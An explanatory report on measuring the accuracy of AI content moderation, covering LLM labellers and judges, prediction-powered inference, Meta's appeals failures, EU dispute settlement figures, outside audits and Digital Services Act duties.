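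*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this type of correction, estimating r and f from cases that people have labelled. But estimating an f of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 harmless views with human labels, as many as measuring prevalence without AI. Pinterest usually monitors the error rates without correcting for them, and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. It also treats sudden rises as suspect until it has relabelled the same sample and sent the most influential cases to experts.

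Changing the labelling model can also change the result. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single human reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more. If the reviewer found 80% of violations, Claude would find 66% and Gemini 84%, so switching from Claude to Gemini would raise the number detected by 27% even if nothing on the platform had changed. Pinterest guards against such shifts by regularly testing its labelling system on both an unchanged set of posts and new posts. A different score on the unchanged set points to a technical fault, while a lower score on new posts suggests that the system is less accurate on new kinds of content.

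### Why a judge can hide the enforcer's mistakes

An AI judge, meaning a model that labels another system's decisions as right or wrong, is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as that system. Suppose 9% of an AI's removals are wrong. The judge misreads the rules in mostly the same ways, so it labels only 20% of the wrongful removals as wrong, along with 1% of the correct ones. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, would then appear to be 97.3% when it is actually 91%. Having the judge label a million removals would reduce the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

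The same judge can also distort a comparison between the AI and human reviewers. If human reviewers are wrong as often as the AI but make different mistakes, the judge might catch 90% of theirs and put their precision at 91.0%. The AI would appear six points better than people, although the two are equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons are more fragile than single estimates because a judge's error rates may differ between the systems it compares.

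Kim and colleagues found that the AI judges they tested were especially generous to weaker models from the judges' own company, and they recommend checking each pair of judge and model against correct answers. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and another kind of AI judge, built to make decisions, graded against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident mistakes, even when set to high effort. Some of these may have been cases where the human raters disagreed, and grading differs from moderation, but the result is a reason not to rely on one AI to confirm another's accuracy.

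### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap AI labels with a small random set of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate how far the AI is off on the cases that people have also judged, and subtract that error from the AI's overall result:

estimate = average AI label on N cases − average of (AI label − human label) on n cases.

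Take the judge that shares the enforcer's mistakes. It labels 100,000 removals and calls 2.7% of them wrongful. People judge a random 3,000 other removals and find 9% wrongful, while the AI again says 2.7%. The AI is 6.3 points too low on these cases, so the corrected estimate is 2.7% + 6.3% = 9%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(s²_d / n + s²_AI / N),

where s²_d is the variance of the difference between the AI and human labels and s²_AI is the variance of the AI labels. If the AI usually agrees with people, s²_d is small and a few human labels are enough. If it often disagrees, the estimate is still correct on average, but the margin can be wider than with human labels alone.

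*PPI++* (2023) addresses that weakness by multiplying the AI's contribution by a weight, which is near zero when the AI labels are uninformative. The table shows how many human labels each method needs to estimate a precision of 91% to within one percentage point, given 100,000 AI labels. Without the AI labels, the estimate would need 3,150 human labels. The PPI++ figures assume the best possible weight.

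| AI judge | Wrongful removals caught | Correct removals disputed | Precision without correction | Human labels, original method | Human labels, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 1% | 91.0% | 720 | 670 |
| Shares the enforcer's mistakes | 20% | 1% | 97.3% | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| Careless | 50% | 10% | 86.4% | 5,400 | 2,800 |

An accurate judge saves more than three-quarters of the human work, but the judge that shares the enforcer's mistakes saves almost none. The correction still reveals those shared mistakes.

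The claim in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone holds only when there are many human labels, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. The platform has to estimate the best weight for the AI labels from those same human labels. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between the AI and human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 3,000 human labels, a correlation of 0.02 is enough, but with 50, as a platform might have for a small language, it must exceed 0.14. Mani and colleagues also found that the method tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. To correct this, the platform can split the human labels in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two results.

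Rare violations are harder to measure. The AI described earlier, which finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, is right about 99.9% of the time, yet its mistakes are about as common as violations. Measuring a prevalence of 0.10% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 422,000 human labels with the original method, more than the 384,000 needed without AI. PPI++ would need about 220,000 at best.

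Stratified sampling works much better here. If the AI labels a few million views and people check about 4,000 that it flagged and 42,000 that it did not, the margin of error is also about 0.01 percentage points. But the unflagged sample would contain only about four missed violations, so a cautious platform would have people check more views.

The correction also depends on how the platform chooses and uses its human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the human-labelled cases come from the same population as the rest, so a platform can't just reuse appeals or the difficult cases that its AI sent to reviewers. The platform also needs fresh labels after using an earlier set to improve the AI's prompt, because the AI will look more accurate on cases it was tuned to get right. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), planners who treat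 AI labels as true will collect too few human labels.

Human labellers should not see the AI's answer before they give their own. If automation bias leads them to copy it, the measured difference between AI and human labels shrinks towards zero, so the correction removes little of the error.

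## Appeals as a remedy and as a source of evidence

A random sample can show that 9% of a platform's removals are wrong, but it leads to corrections only for the few users whose posts were sampled. Everyone else whose post was wrongly removed has to appeal. Appeals also bring in facts that no sample of posts contains, for example that a hacker had taken over the account. They are a poor measure of the overall error rate, though, because people who appeal differ from people who don't.

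### What a working appeal needs

Users need to be told that the platform has acted, which rule they broke, and which post broke it. If they don't know which post it was, they can do little more on appeal than insist on their innocence. In 2025 the BBC spoke to a 21-year-old woman in Texas whom Instagram had suspended for child sexual exploitation without telling her which post was at fault. She could only guess that it was a photograph of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. If she had known, she could have sent proof of their ages.

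Users who appeal need a chance to explain themselves, because they often know something the platform doesn't. The Oversight Board wants them to be able to give written reasons. It also suggests that platforms test labels such as "it's satire", which would alert whoever decides the appeal to a possible exception in the rules.

That decision-maker should be independent of the first decision, which in practice means judging the case before learning the original outcome. Human review alone is not enough. For example, when Instagram banned a London teacher over alleged child exploitation, a human apparently did check the case, but upheld the ban, which Instagram later called a mistake.

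How quickly a platform must decide an appeal depends on what the user loses each day. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. According to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March and refused their appeal a week later. Meta told them in the refusal that it would permanently delete all their information and that they could not request another review. A platform should keep a disabled account's data until every route of appeal has closed. In the EU, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that hears disputes between users and platforms, accepts cases up to six months after a suspension.

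A successful appeal has to undo the whole penalty. In a Romanian case, the Appeals Centre recommended that TikTok restore a post and delete the resulting "strike" (recorded violation), and TikTok did both. The platform must also stop the same mistake from recurring. Five minutes after Instagram restored the Dutch shop owner's business account, it suspended her personal one.

### The mistaken bans of 2025

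For months in 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram and Facebook, often for child sexual exploitation. CTV News' *meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons* describes the same pattern in North America and Europe. Meta acknowledged that it had banned some Facebook Groups in error but denied any wider problem.

Meta nevertheless reversed many of the bans that the BBC asked about. The woman in Texas had already appealed, but she got her account back, without explanation, about seven hours after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. Meta also deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened, according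 to The Next Web. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case had to rely on employees she knew. All three got further through the press or personal contacts than through the official process.

If Meta could recognise a mistake within hours of a reporter's email, it could probably have recognised it when the user appealed. The reversals are therefore good evidence that the appeals process failed in those cases, but weak evidence of how common the mistakes were. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. Even if 99% of those removals were right, Meta would have falsely accused the holders of 6,350 accounts.

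Unexplained bans have continued. In October 2026 Meta banned the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and then apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts. Testing that accusation would require error rates for different groups of accounts, which Meta has not published.

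### When the same model hears the appeal

Suppose a model wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. An independent reviewer who gets 10% of cases wrong would restore 900 accounts. If the same model reviewed the same posts again and repeated its answer 95% of the time, it would restore 50. The Oversight Board notes that an appeal against an account ban is not effective if the platform puts the same inputs through the same automated process and expects a different result.

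The platform may not notice the failure, because a 5% reversal rate looks like excellent enforcement. Meta reportedly trained its models partly on reviewers' decisions on appeals, which is reasonable while people make those decisions. If a model makes them instead, its mistakes enter the training data labeled as correct, and later models can learn to repeat them.

A model can still be useful in an appeal if it now has the user's explanation or the rest of the conversation, if it is told to look for exceptions, or if it differs from the first model and makes different mistakes. A platform could sensibly let software grant appeals but not refuse them. Users with an obvious case would get their accounts back within minutes, and human reviewers would handle the rest. The platform would have to check a sample of the automatic reversals, since rule-breakers will soon learn which explanations work.

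### The Oversight Board's decision on a disabled account

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a disabled account, which belonged to the Instagram user who had posted a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board upheld the permanent ban because the threats were severe, but it found failures of due process towards the journalist and people who lose their accounts.

Meta's delay in reviewing the threats left the journalist at risk for a long time and gave the account holder fewer chances to understand what he had done wrong and stop. Instagram had no moderate penalty to apply in the meantime, because Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It can only stop them from broadcasting live, which it had done to this account ten times. Users with fewer than 1,000 followers can't broadcast live anyway. Meta's public explanations were also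 confusing, because on one page users may face a 30-day restriction on posting after five strikes, and on another only after ten.

The Board heard from the journalist but not from the account holder, because Meta had referred the case itself. It also received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had never posted anything like the child exploitation content Meta accused them of posting. Others said Meta had refused their appeals within moments. One comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* says the appeal felt like "a second automated step rather than meaningful review".

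People satisfied with a decision rarely write to the Board, so the comments can't show how often Meta gets bans wrong. They are still useful for identifying which failures to look for, and they closely match what users told the BBC.

The Board asked platforms to disclose the role of automation in reviews and penalties, to let banned users keep access to the reasons for the ban, and to publish the number of disabled accounts by rule, region and language. It also asked them to prioritize human review in "edge cases". Because the case was a pilot, these are guiding principles for the whole industry, not formal recommendations to Meta. The Board expects to issue formal recommendations in later account cases, but McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that it does not yet have a mandate to accept such cases.

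If an "edge case" means one the model classifies with low confidence, someone it wrongly classifies as a child abuser with high confidence won't get a human review. The Board says human review matters most where a single violation is enough for a ban. That is a better test because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

Human review of every such appeal may be less expensive than it sounds. McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for legitimate reasons. If it disables two billion and one owner in a thousand appeals, there would be two million appeals a year. At ten minutes each, about 190 full-time reviewers could decide them all. If one owner in a hundred appealed, Meta would need about 1,900.

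### Meta's promise that people decide

In its March 2026 statement on content enforcement, Meta says that people already make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". But many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board believed that no person had looked at their case. The Next Web reports that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to handle appeals, and that it later laid off people who did that work.

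These accounts may all be accurate. Software could reject some appeals early and leave a person to decide only the rest. A person might approve the software's answer in a few seconds and send a standard reply, which would look automated to the user. The complaints to the BBC date from 2025, before Meta's statement, so Meta's practice may have changed since. Meta's promise also covers only disabled accounts. Software may still decide an appeal about a single post, as it did with the post about Al-Shifa Hospital. A violation from a single post still counts towards a ban.

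Meta told the New York Times that its older tools, not its new models, had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models, but the appeals process is supposed to catch mistakes whichever tool makes them.

Meta could settle most of this by telling each appellant whether a person decided their case and publishing how long those reviews take. McConnell likewise wants platforms to tell users whether and how they used AI.

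### Outside dispute bodies in the EU

EU users who lose an appeal, or who reported a post that stayed up, can take the dispute to an independent body. Eleven such bodies now exist. All of them are free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The platform pays whether it wins or loses, but does not have to follow the decision.

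These bodies often rule without seeing the post, so the figures need careful reading. If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide in the user's favor by default. A default decision is not evidence that the platform made a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) counts default decisions separately from its other decisions. In the table, the numbers of default decisions for each type of dispute are approximate.

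| Dispute about | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned after seeing it | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 |
| All | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

If the defaults counted as reversals, the overall rate would be 88% instead of 59%. The gap is widest for suspended accounts, whose owners have the most to lose and almost never get a real review. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the ban, or sent only the text of the user's profile. If a platform really can't find the post, its own staff can't have reviewed the ban properly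 either.

The 35% reversal rate for accounts is therefore weak evidence of how many of the disputed bans were unjustified. Platforms may be more willing to send the content when the violation is clear, in which case the true share is higher. The Appeals Centre also did not accept cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it could not help people facing the most damaging false accusations of 2025.

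The latest figures run from October 2025 to September 2026 and overlap the earlier ones by six months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes and a 74% reversal rate where reviewers saw the content. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds that the rate is based on nearly 5,000 decisions. Part of the rise from 59% comes from the growing number of scam cases, in which the Appeals Centre found violations 86% of the time. But if scams made up 1,000 of 5,000 decisions, the rate for everything else was still about 71%. Platforms continued to withhold content, and Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items the Appeals Centre requested.

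*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. That figure includes defaults. In cases that received a substantive legal review, the rate was 72.1%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are needed, but they also report that users got what they had asked for in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta, compared with 69% against TikTok.

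Appeals take time, and winning one does not guarantee a remedy. The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute and has since cut that by two weeks. A Czech photographer whose nude picture Facebook had wrongly removed filed a dispute in December 2025 and got the picture back in March. Three civil society groups received more than 1,000 decisions on hateful posts that platforms had left up. The Appeals Centre ruled for the groups in about two-thirds of those disputes but knows of only a handful in which the platform acted on the decision.

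The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, conducted externally for the European Commission and published in November 2026, concluded that the system works but depends on better cooperation between the dispute settlement bodies and the platforms. It examined problems including the exchange of case information and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions.

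### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeals systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. This rate and the Appeals Centre's 74% cover only the decisions that people chose to contest, so neither should be read as the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong.

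The hypothetical platforms below each remove 100,000 posts. In the first two columns, whoever decides the appeals is always correct. The last column shows platform B again, but the model that removed the posts also decides the appeals and reverses its decision in 5% of them.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform B, same model hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 (2%) | 30,000 (30%) | 30,000 (30%) |
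| Share of wrongly treated users who appeal | 49% | 7% | 7% |
| Share of other users who appeal | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Appeals | 1,960 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Removals reversed | 980 | 2,100 | 210 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Wrongful removals never corrected | 1,020 | 27,900 | 29,895 |

Platforms A and B have the same reversal rate, although B makes 15 times as many mistakes. A has clear notices and a simple form, so nearly half of the people it wrongs appeal. Most of B's users give up. In the last column the rate falls to 5%, which looks like an improvement and is the worst result of all. Only 105 of the 210 reversals correct a mistake, because the model changes its answer just as often on posts that did break a rule. With accurate appeals, the general formula is

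reversal rate = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b),

where e is the share of removals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b is the share of other users who do. A platform that publishes only its reversal rate leaves all three unknown.

The rate depends on who complains. The three civil society groups, which look for hate speech and know the rules, submitted close to half of the cases that the Appeals Centre reviewed about content left up. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its cases. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another organisation submitted hundreds of racist comments for review, and the Appeals Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 that it had reviewed by the time of its report. These results show that platforms left up a lot of obvious abuse, but they can't show what share of all reports the platforms handle badly.

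Fees have a similar effect. If an appeal costs money that the user gets back only by winning, it is worthwhile when

chance of winning > fee / (fee + value of winning).

If appealing costs €10, refunded on success, someone who values a post at €10 will appeal only if they think their chance of winning is better than even. For someone whose account is worth €90 to them, any chance above 10% is enough. The fee discourages hopeless appeals and so tends to raise the reversal rate, but it also discourages good appeals about minor posts and shuts out people who can't afford it.

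Sullivan and colleagues regret that such fees have disappeared. They cite a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which an outside appeals body made platforms' decisions more accurate. In that experiment, complainants paid a fee and got it back only if they won, the platform paid only if it lost, and the decisions were binding. The present system has none of these features, so the result may not carry over. Sullivan and colleagues write from an industry partnership that works with platforms, which have to pay for these cases, but their practical point still holds, because a body that charges users will lose them to one that doesn't.

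### Learning from appeals

Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of mistakes. If platforms were right to reverse nearly 50 million decisions in the EU, they made at least that many errors, and probably many more that nobody contested.

To find mistaken removals that nobody appealed, the platform can give a random sample of unappealed removals the same review as an appeal. In a sample of 500, about 5 removals would be wrong at platform A and about 146 at platform B, a difference that the reversal rate does not show. At ten minutes each, the 500 reviews take one person about two working weeks. The platform should also have a second person re-examine a random sample of refused appeals, because otherwise it won't learn how often its appeals process is wrong.

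Appeals can reveal mistakes that sampling misses. If hackers post illegal material from a stolen account, an expert who sees only the post will rightly mark the removal as correct. But punishing the account's owner is a mistake, and the platform finds that out only if the owner can explain what happened and somebody reads the explanation. Hackers had taken over Athenia Rodney's accounts before Meta deleted them, and several people who wrote to the Oversight Board said they had also lost accounts that strangers had taken over.

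Appeals can also give early warning of a fault. Suppose a platform normally reverses 40 removals of Portuguese-language content a day on appeal under its nudity rule, and the number jumps to 200. Something has probably gone wrong with that rule, and the platform can investigate before experts have labelled enough random cases to confirm it. The signal is useful only while the notices and the appeal form stay the same. If a platform redesigns the form in the week it installs a new model, it will not know whether the form or the model caused a change in reversals.

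## Outside audit and legal requirements

Platforms collect most of the evidence about their own moderation and choose how much of it to publish. Meta, for example, says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people but has published few details of the test. An outside auditor could check the claim if Meta supplied the right records. EU law gives auditors broad access to large platforms but doesn't require them to check whether an AI system is better than the reviewers it replaces.

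### What an auditor has to see

A platform's own summary of its test can't verify a claim like Meta's. The auditor needs the material behind the summary.

| What the auditor needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The original posts, with the context that the AI and the reviewers had | Nobody outside can tell which decisions were correct |
| The reference labels, and who gave them | The labels may repeat the AI's mistakes or the reviewers' |
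| Results for each language and policy area | A good average may hide a failure in one language |
| A dated record of changes to the model, prompt, policy and thresholds | The platform may have tested one system and deployed another |
| The power to draw the sample | The platform may leave out cases the AI got wrong |

The auditor's most important power is to choose the sample. The auditor should get a complete list of decision numbers, check its length against the platform's published totals, pick numbers at random and request those cases. Some may be missing, since platforms have told Appeals Centre Europe that they couldn't find the posts behind certain bans. If the auditor requests 1,000 removals, receives 950 and finds 86 of them wrong, precision in the sample could be from 86.4% to 91.4%, depending on how many of the 50 missing removals were wrong. The auditor should publish the whole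 range, because otherwise a platform could raise its reported precision by failing to supply its worst cases. To find missed violations, the auditor needs a second sample, drawn from the posts that users viewed.

The cost would be modest for a company of Meta's size. Suppose reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, the AI gets 8.7% wrong, and both are wrong in 3.5%. An auditor would need about 5,400 cases for an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% significance level, that the AI makes fewer errors. Experts would settle only the 630 or so cases on which the AI and the reviewers disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. Repeating this in all 24 official EU languages would take about 15,000 rulings on disagreements, or 150 working days of expert time at 100 rulings a day.

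Timing is a bigger obstacle to an audit than cost. The auditor needs to compare the AI's decisions with those of ordinary reviewers on the same cases, and a platform that has already dismissed its reviewers can't supply their decisions. The audit therefore has to take place before the dismissals, unless the platform keeps a holdout.

### Auditing the process and auditing the outcomes

A process audit checks whether a company followed its procedures, such as running the tests it promised and training its staff, while an outcome audit checks whether its moderation decisions were right.

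A company can pass a process audit and still fail an outcome audit. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals sent a randomly chosen 5–10% of draft opinions to a quality review. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a 2019 study which found that this review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back. A process audit would have confirmed that the reviews took place, but finding out how little they achieved required measuring outcomes.

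Outcome audits go out of date. A sample from March reveals little about a model the platform installs in April. A process audit can check that every new model has to pass the same tests, and could show whether Muse Spark passed them before it replaced Gemini at Meta.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in 2022, puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These are the duties that bear most directly on automated moderation:

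| Article | What a very large platform must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 42 | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation, every six months and for each official EU language in which it uses automation | How to define accuracy, and how much is enough |
| 17 and 24 | Give affected users a statement of reasons, including any use of automation, and send it to a public database | How anyone outside can check the reasons |
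| 20 | Decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means | How much work the person must do |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before deploying functionalities likely to have a critical impact on them | Whether replacing reviewers counts |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether the auditor must re-judge moderation decisions |
| 42 | Disclose its moderation staff for each official EU language, with their qualifications and training | How many people are enough |

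The Act doesn't define accuracy, which is a serious gap. If one view in a thousand shows violating content, a system that never removes anything is right 99.9% of the time. Measuring precision and recall would reveal this failure, but the Act doesn't mention either.

The Act requires a person to be involved in appeals, but not in first decisions. Software may remove a post or ban an account on its own, provided the user gets a statement of reasons, which isn't required for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", a category that covers much spam. Read literally, the rule on appeals covers successful ones too, so a platform that lets software restore accounts would still need qualified staff to supervise it. But an employee who approves the software's answer in a few seconds might satisfy the wording, and people who work that way miss many of a machine's errors.

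Article 34 comes closest to requiring platforms to assess a switch to AI moderation before making it. It lists content moderation systems among the things platforms must consider, and requires them to take regional and linguistic aspects into account. That makes a good case for assessing a change as large as Meta's in advance. A company might argue that the duty doesn't apply because reorganising its review staff is not a "functionality". Even if the duty applies, the Act sets no minimum standard for passing, and the public may wait a long time for the results, because the platform doesn't have to publish its assessment until three months after it receives the year's audit report.

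Platforms must give auditors "access to all relevant data and premises" and may not try to influence them. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

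The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the platform met its duties. A platform could therefore get a positive opinion for reporting its error rates properly even if those rates were very high. After any opinion other than "positive", the platform has a month to say how it will respond. It can decline a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

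Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission or the national regulator require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. The Commission could use this power to obtain the benchmarks and test results that Meta has not disclosed.

### What the reports and the database reveal

The first transparency reports in a common format came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms with the 630 million statements of reasons those platforms had sent to the public database. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency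 and completeness.

Platforms claimed near-perfect accuracy for their automated systems, while YouTube reported a recall close to zero on users' content. YouTube probably calculates recall in an unusual way; otherwise, its software misses almost every violation. Neither figure is useful for deciding whether a platform can do without its reviewers.

The database is also a poor guide to how much work software has taken over. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their statements for that half-year as fully automated, although the Oversight Board says software makes most of Meta's decisions. Meta may count a decision as partly automated if people had some role elsewhere in the process.

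Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) had already found that the reports and the database disagreed about automation at Facebook and Instagram, and warned that self-reporting lets platforms disclose selectively. They proposed checking the two sources against each other and against the platforms' internal data. Early research also found that platforms tended to cite their terms of service in general without naming the rule a user had broken. This research includes *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), which studied 439 million statements.

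Outsiders can sometimes catch a wrong number using only public statistics. Trujillo and colleagues noticed that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country with about 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month. Error rates can't be checked against public statistics in this way. The database doesn't help either, because its 630 million records describe each decision without identifying the post, so outsiders can't tell whether any removal was correct.

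### Using appeals to test a target

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a check that requires no sample of posts. It relies on the minimum that successful appeals set for the number of wrongful removals. If that minimum is already higher than the error rate the platform said it would accept, the platform has missed its target, whoever did or didn't appeal. The test is

(1 − ε) × R / D > b,

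where D is the number of removals, R is the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal, ε is the share of reversals that did not really admit a mistake, and b is the highest share of wrongful removals that the platform had promised to allow.

In the paper's example, a platform makes a million removals, promises that no more than 3% will be wrong, and reverses 47,000. Even if a third of those reversals were made out of goodwill rather than to correct errors, the platform would have missed its target. The conclusion fails only if goodwill accounts for more than 36.2% of the reversals. The check can also detect a missed target early. If every reversal counts as an error, the platform passes its limit of 30,000 once 64% of the reversals have come in.

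Reversals count only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same standard, so restoring an account because its owner proved that hackers had used it doesn't count. Passing the test also proves nothing, because a platform that uses a model to review appeals against its own decisions would pass easily.

Agarwal and colleagues developed the method in theory but have not tried it on real data. They also note that outsiders can't apply it under the DSA, because the law requires platforms to report the accuracy they achieved but not to declare a target beforehand. If a platform defines accuracy by the outcome of complaints, the comparison becomes circular. Publishing a target for each policy and language would take little effort and would let anyone with the appeal figures catch some of the worst failures.

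### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Commission issued the first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. X had broken transparency duties, including those on its advertising archive, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The decision did not concern the accuracy of X's moderation. *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, reports that in 2026 the Commission also found that the shopping site AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risk of counterfeit goods, and gave it until 20 October to submit a plan.

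In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals system made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed with a moderation decision. Meta denied breaking the law (The Irish Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*, 2025). On 30 November 2026 the Commission settled the case by making a set of promises from Meta legally binding, and it gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

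Users who appeal will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). These changes are useful, especially for someone who can prove a ban was a mistake, but they don't determine who reads the explanation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work software will do.

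The Commission told Ströbele Romero (2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*) that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but in early December it had none under way on Meta's moderation or complaints.

Three days after the settlement, the European Commission issued another preliminary finding, this time on scam advertisements. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accuses Meta of failing to assess the risk properly or take effective measures against it. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, so the assessments had done little to reduce it.

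Among other remedies, the Commission suggests giving human reviewers adequate training and resources to recognise scams. Meta had named scams among the tasks best suited to its new models. The two positions are compatible, since the Commission also wants better detection, but a company that cuts its reviewers may now have to explain how the remaining ones can do the job. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

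### British, European and American rules outside the DSA

The duties on illegal content in Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 have applied since March 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends in its codes of practice that large platforms set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation, give their teams enough resources to meet them, and train their moderators. When platforms plan those resources, they should consider the languages that British users speak and sudden events that increase the workload. A platform can choose other measures if they meet the Act's duties, so the codes don't guarantee any number of jobs. The Act also requires a new risk assessment before a platform makes a significant change to the design or operation of its service, which would seem to include replacing most reviewers with software.

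Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This probably covers an automated decision to close an account that supports a business, but not one to hide a single comment.

The exceptions are wide. A company can automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the user, if the law authorises them or if the user explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the user ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In practice, Article 22 mostly supports a right to a human appeal and offers little to the victim of a threat that software failed to remove.

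The rule may also get weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make the contract exception easier to use, and the British Parliament relaxed the UK's version the same year.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight, to listed uses in high-risk areas such as policing, education and employment. Ordinary platform moderation is not listed, so these requirements don't cover it. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, and the Commission proposed postponing them, but a delay would not affect moderation. Software that evaluates the performance of a platform's human reviewers could count as high-risk, because it affects people at work, even though the software that replaces those reviewers does not.

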